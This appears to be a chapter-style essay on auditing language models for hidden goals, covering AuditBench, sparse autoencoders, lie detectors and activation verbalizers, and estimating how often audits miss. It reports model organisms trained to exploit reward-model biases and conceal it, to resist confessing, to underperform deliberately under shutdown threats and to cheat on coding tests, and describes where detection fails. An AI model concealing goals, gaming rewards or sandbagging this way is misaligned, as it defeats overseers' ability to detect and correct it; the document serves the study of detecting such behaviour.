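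Each trial has to use a different model with a different goal. A thousand transcripts from one model organism can show precisely how often a feature responds to that model's goal, but they count as only one trial of whether the dictionary has a feature for an arbitrary goal.

### The audit by four teams

In the best-known test of this kind, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, four teams examined Anthropic's score-seeking model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers planted the goal. They trained the model on invented documents about a University of Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, including a preference for recipes that include chocolate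 and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. An audit can therefore succeed against a model trained to hide its aim. But one failure in four attempts is compatible with failure rates from under 1 per cent to about 81 per cent. The teams also examined the same model, so their success is weak evidence that audits would find other goals.

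Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, instead of the human teams. The agent could talk to the model and, in some conditions, use an SAE, search the model's training data or read descriptions from an activation verbalizer. To succeed, it had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour, which was that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models.

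The researchers trained the SAE on general text without the invented documents. It gave the agent features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. The SAE did not reliably raise the success rate in any condition. In an earlier Anthropic experiment that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model organism and failed with one trained without the invented documents.

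The value of an inactive feature on this model therefore depended on the text used to train the SAE. Anthropic could choose the right text because it had written the documents. If a goal arises by accident, auditors won't know which documents to include. If they have the training data, they may not need the SAE. Agents whose search was limited to the part of the data containing the invented documents often found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model".

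The features that pointed to the goal in these audits were about chocolate and reward models, so a search for labels such as "deception" would have found neither. An active feature can also look harmless. An auditor who saw the chocolate feature during a conversation about brownies would have no reason to investigate.

### A benchmark of 56 models

*AuditBench* is the broadest test so far. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, are visible in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

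Each behaviour appears in four models, each trained differently. Researchers taught half of the models the behaviour through example conversations and the other half through documents describing it. They then trained all of the models not to confess, some only by showing them good evasive answers and others by also penalising confessions.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an investigation as successful if any guess was right.

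| Tools available to the agent | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied raw-text prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many forced openings to the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to write large numbers of prompts, and none used the target model's internals. SAEs provided little benefit on any of the four types of model. Some other tools that read or change activations helped with the easiest type, but on average such tools made the agent slightly worse at auditing models whose training had penalised confessions.

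This test is fairly generous to SAEs in one respect, because the agent did not have to choose which features to watch in advance. The SAE tool processed 50 general prompts and collected the 50 strongest features at each token. A language model then discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. But the audit could still miss a goal if the goal's feature was weak, the language model mistook it for noise, or the general prompts never activated it.

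The SAE clearly helped in one case, a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The chat-only agent missed this scepticism in 15 of 16 investigations. With the SAE, the agent found it in 8 of 16, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. Two of the prompt-writing tools did better, with 15 successes out of 16 each. As in the chocolate case, the useful features described the subject of the hidden behaviour rather than deception.

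In another case, the agent failed to use relevant features that the SAE had found. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected answers only for the known tests. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. The illustrative calculation above leaves out failures like this, where a relevant feature is active but the auditor does not understand why it matters.

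Because of such failures, the success rates in *AuditBench* describe entire investigations and cannot be converted directly into a miss rate for features. They do give a rough idea of how reassuring it should be when an audit finds nothing. The following table assumes that an audit that fails to find a behaviour reports nothing, and that audits never report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

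| Type of audit | Success rate | A 5% suspicion falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompting tool, all models | 58.0% | 2.2% |
| Average tool, easiest type of model | 51.3% | 2.5% |
| Chat only, all models | 35.5% | 3.3% |
| Average tool, hardest type of model | 22.2% | 3.9% |

Even the best tool would reduce the suspicion by only a little more than half. The assumption about false alarms is also too optimistic, because every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. To learn how often the agent wrongly accuses a model, researchers would need to include some models with no hidden behaviour and let the agent report that it had found nothing. False accusations could be a real problem, since models steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct they had not been trained to commit.

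The benchmark also covers only 14 different behaviours, although each tool had 896 attempts (16 investigations of each of 56 models). A tool that found all 14 could still miss up to 19 per cent of similar behaviours, at 95 per cent confidence. Even if the 56 models counted as independent trials, a perfect score would only lower that limit to slightly above 5 per cent.

These results undermine the assumption that a hidden goal which escapes behavioural tests will usually show up in the features. Looking inside a model may still be useful, though. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the features. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an auditing game in which behaviour alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

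### Biases without concealment

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested more models but fewer hidden behaviours. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models three times each.

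The auditor began with ten answers that showed the bias, so it did not have to find a situation that triggered the behaviour, which is one of the main obstacles to an audit. It could ask further questions, read the model's written reasoning and use tools including an SAE whose labels the researchers had rewritten using clinical text. A language model scored the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5.

The auditor was best at recovering the racial bias and worst at recovering the age bias. SAE features, steering towards honesty, and a tool that translates activations into likely words all helped with the racial bias. But steering towards honesty reduced the average score for the age bias by 0.21 points. A tool's success on one hidden behaviour therefore did not reliably predict its success on another, even though the researchers used the same base model and similar training.

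When the auditor relied on behaviour alone, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with whether a model mentioned the bias in its reasoning. This suggests that many successful audits found biases that a careful reader of that reasoning could also have found. Inactive features would be most valuable for models that never state their bias, where the behavioural audits did worst.

Deception features might have been the wrong features to monitor in these models. Wang and colleagues trained the models only to select biased answers, not to conceal anything, so the models' deception features could be correctly inactive, as with the loan model.

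### Lie detectors on unfamiliar lies

If lying has a common signature, a detector developed on known lies should also respond to new ones. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in 12 settings, with about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. The lies included false statements on behalf of an employer, flattering agreement with a user's mistake and deliberately poor chess moves.

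To identify lies, the researchers first asked the model a question neutrally and recorded its answer. They then asked again under pressure, for example by threatening to shut the model down if it played chess too well, and looked for a contradiction. GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with full information about each case and changed about a quarter of the labels.

The researchers trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. They measured success with the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen truthful answer. Guessing would give 0.5. On the kinds of lie used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model.

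A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can miss far more than 5 per cent of lies. Suppose the scores of lies and of truthful answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor sets the threshold so that 2 per cent of truthful answers raise an alarm. The detector would catch about 61 per cent of lies. With an AUROC of 0.725, the middle of the range for unfamiliar lies, it would catch about 11 per cent. If the auditor had put the chance of a lie at 5 per cent, the absence of an alarm would lower it to 2.1 per cent at the higher AUROC and to 4.5 per cent at the lower.

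A detector trained on models that denied being able to read pictures made of text characters also worked well on deliberately bad chess, probably because both involve feigned inability. But detectors trained on other kinds of lie could hardly detect deliberate underperformance. Hopkins and colleagues think the detectors learned superficial features of each setting. They cite *Liars' Bench* (2025), an earlier collection of tests on which lie detectors also failed to generalise from one type of lie to another.

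Some of the missed cases may not have been lies. In one setting, the researchers showed the model examples in which the starred answer was always right, then gave it a question with a wrong answer starred. The model often chose the starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star. If the process that writes the explanation has no access to the reason for the choice, the model is making up a plausible reason rather than hiding the real one. In that case, a detector that found no deception would be correct, although the explanation would still mislead the user.

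These detectors judge transcripts rather than SAE features, so their miss rates do not apply to those features. Hopkins and colleagues say methods based on a model's internal representations might do better. But auditors who choose deception features because they respond to known lies face the same risk, since the features may be responding to the setting of those lies rather than to the deception.

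Simple questioning did surprisingly well in the same study. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked whether a transcript contained a lie. That result concerns falsehoods in controlled tests, and Hopkins and colleagues point out that a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false, as the recipe writer does.

### Verbalizers as a second instrument

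Activation verbalizers could help with goals that are missing from an SAE's dictionary, because they can describe activations in any words instead of choosing from a fixed list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built theirs from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, describes the activations, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to recover them from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is accurate. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

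In the repeated audit of the score-seeking model, agents with the verbalizer identified the root cause even without access to the training data, whereas the SAE had failed. Typically, an agent prompted the model until it showed a strange habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then found descriptions of it as a known bias of reward models. Neither the verbalizer nor the SAE had been trained on the invented documents.

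However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the model organism, so its weights already contained what the model had learned from those documents. Some of the explanation may have come from those weights rather than from the activations. This hardly matters for finding the goal, but it matters more for determining whether the goal influenced a particular answer.

The verbalizer's success also depended on which layer it read. The successful version read a layer just before the middle of the model. Versions trained on layers about two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview's features at a single layer, at about that depth. The best layer may differ between models, but the result shows that a concept can be readable at one layer and apparently absent from another.

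In another experiment, the verbalizer missed something the researchers knew was there. During a test that gave Claude Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it might be in an evaluation. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and found signs of this awareness less often in the verbalizer's descriptions than in the model's own text. The descriptions did not mention it even at tokens right next to a written remark about being evaluated. An auditor who took the lack of any mention as evidence that the model did not suspect a test would have been wrong about responses in which the model had openly said it did.

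Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to how researchers test verbalizers, because a description can contain enough information to reconstruct the activations and still be wrong about what those activations do. In their hypothetical example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and represents a decision to soften bad news. The reference to "sorry" might be enough to identify the state, in which case the claim about the model's decision could be false without making the reconstruction any worse.

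Šekrst and Geld also warn that regulators may treat the absence of an explanation as exoneration. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend confirming a verbalizer's output with other methods. The planted goal in a model organism is useful because it provides a known answer to check against, but there may be no such answer for a hidden goal in an ordinary model.

This criticism weakens explanations of a particular action more than it weakens the use of verbalizers as detectors. An auditor looking for a hidden goal mainly needs the description to include something relevant, and the repeated audit tested that directly against a known answer. But the criticism does apply when an auditor treats a goal's absence from the description as evidence that the model lacks it. If the reconstructor can recover most of an activation from a description that omits the goal, training does little to make the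 verbalizer include it. An SAE can miss a weak or rare concept for much the same reason.

The value of using both instruments therefore depends on how often they miss the same goals. Suppose, as before, that half of all hidden goals have no feature in the SAE's dictionary. If the verbalizer misses 40 per cent of those goals, the two instruments together will miss at least 20 per cent of all goals, and finding nothing with either could lower a 5 per cent suspicion to about 1 per cent. If the verbalizer misses 80 per cent of them, the suspicion cannot fall below 2.1 per cent, which is not much better than the 2.6 per cent possible with the SAE alone. Researchers could measure this overlap by running both instruments on the same large set of model organisms.

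### Planted goals and natural ones

All these estimates are less useful if planted goals are easier to find than goals that arise in ordinary training, and there are reasons to think they are. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research finding that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, and they suggest that natural goals might be more diffuse. Researchers also tend to plant goals that can be described in a sentence. Half of the models in *AuditBench* learned their goals from documents describing them, and those models were easier to audit than the ones that learned from examples.

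But planting a goal can also make it harder to find. Researchers train many model organisms to resist questioning, whereas a model with a natural bias may have no tendency to hide it. The training can also damage a model in ways that interfere with an audit. Wang and colleagues examined 19 small model organisms from an earlier collection and found that one method of reading activations worked better on those that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

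There is no simple way to correct for this damage. The racially biased medical models that had kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more about their bias, but the gender-biased ones that had kept more of their conversational ability revealed less. Narrow training also doesn't always leave readable traces. Wang and colleagues found almost none in the medical models, even in those trained without the general chat data that other researchers recommend adding to reduce them.

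Flaws that arise in ordinary training can provide a more realistic test than planted ones. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had mistaken the user for a native speaker of that language. This led Anthropic to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

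However, Anthropic investigated this flaw because anyone could see the Russian text. A collection of natural flaws includes only those someone has discovered, so it will leave out the hidden goals that every method has missed. It can show that a method sometimes works on natural flaws, but it will make the miss rate look too low.

Auditors therefore have to allow for the possibility that features that detect planted goals well detect natural goals less well. Suppose the features detected 95 per cent of planted goals, and the auditors think the rate for natural goals is equally likely to be 95 per cent or only 16.8 per cent, as in the first example. With a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, inactivity should lower their suspicion of a hidden goal from 5 per cent to about 2.3 per cent. Further tests on the same kind of planted goal would make the 95 per cent figure more precise, but the suspicion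 would stay near 2.3 per cent until the auditors had better evidence about natural goals.
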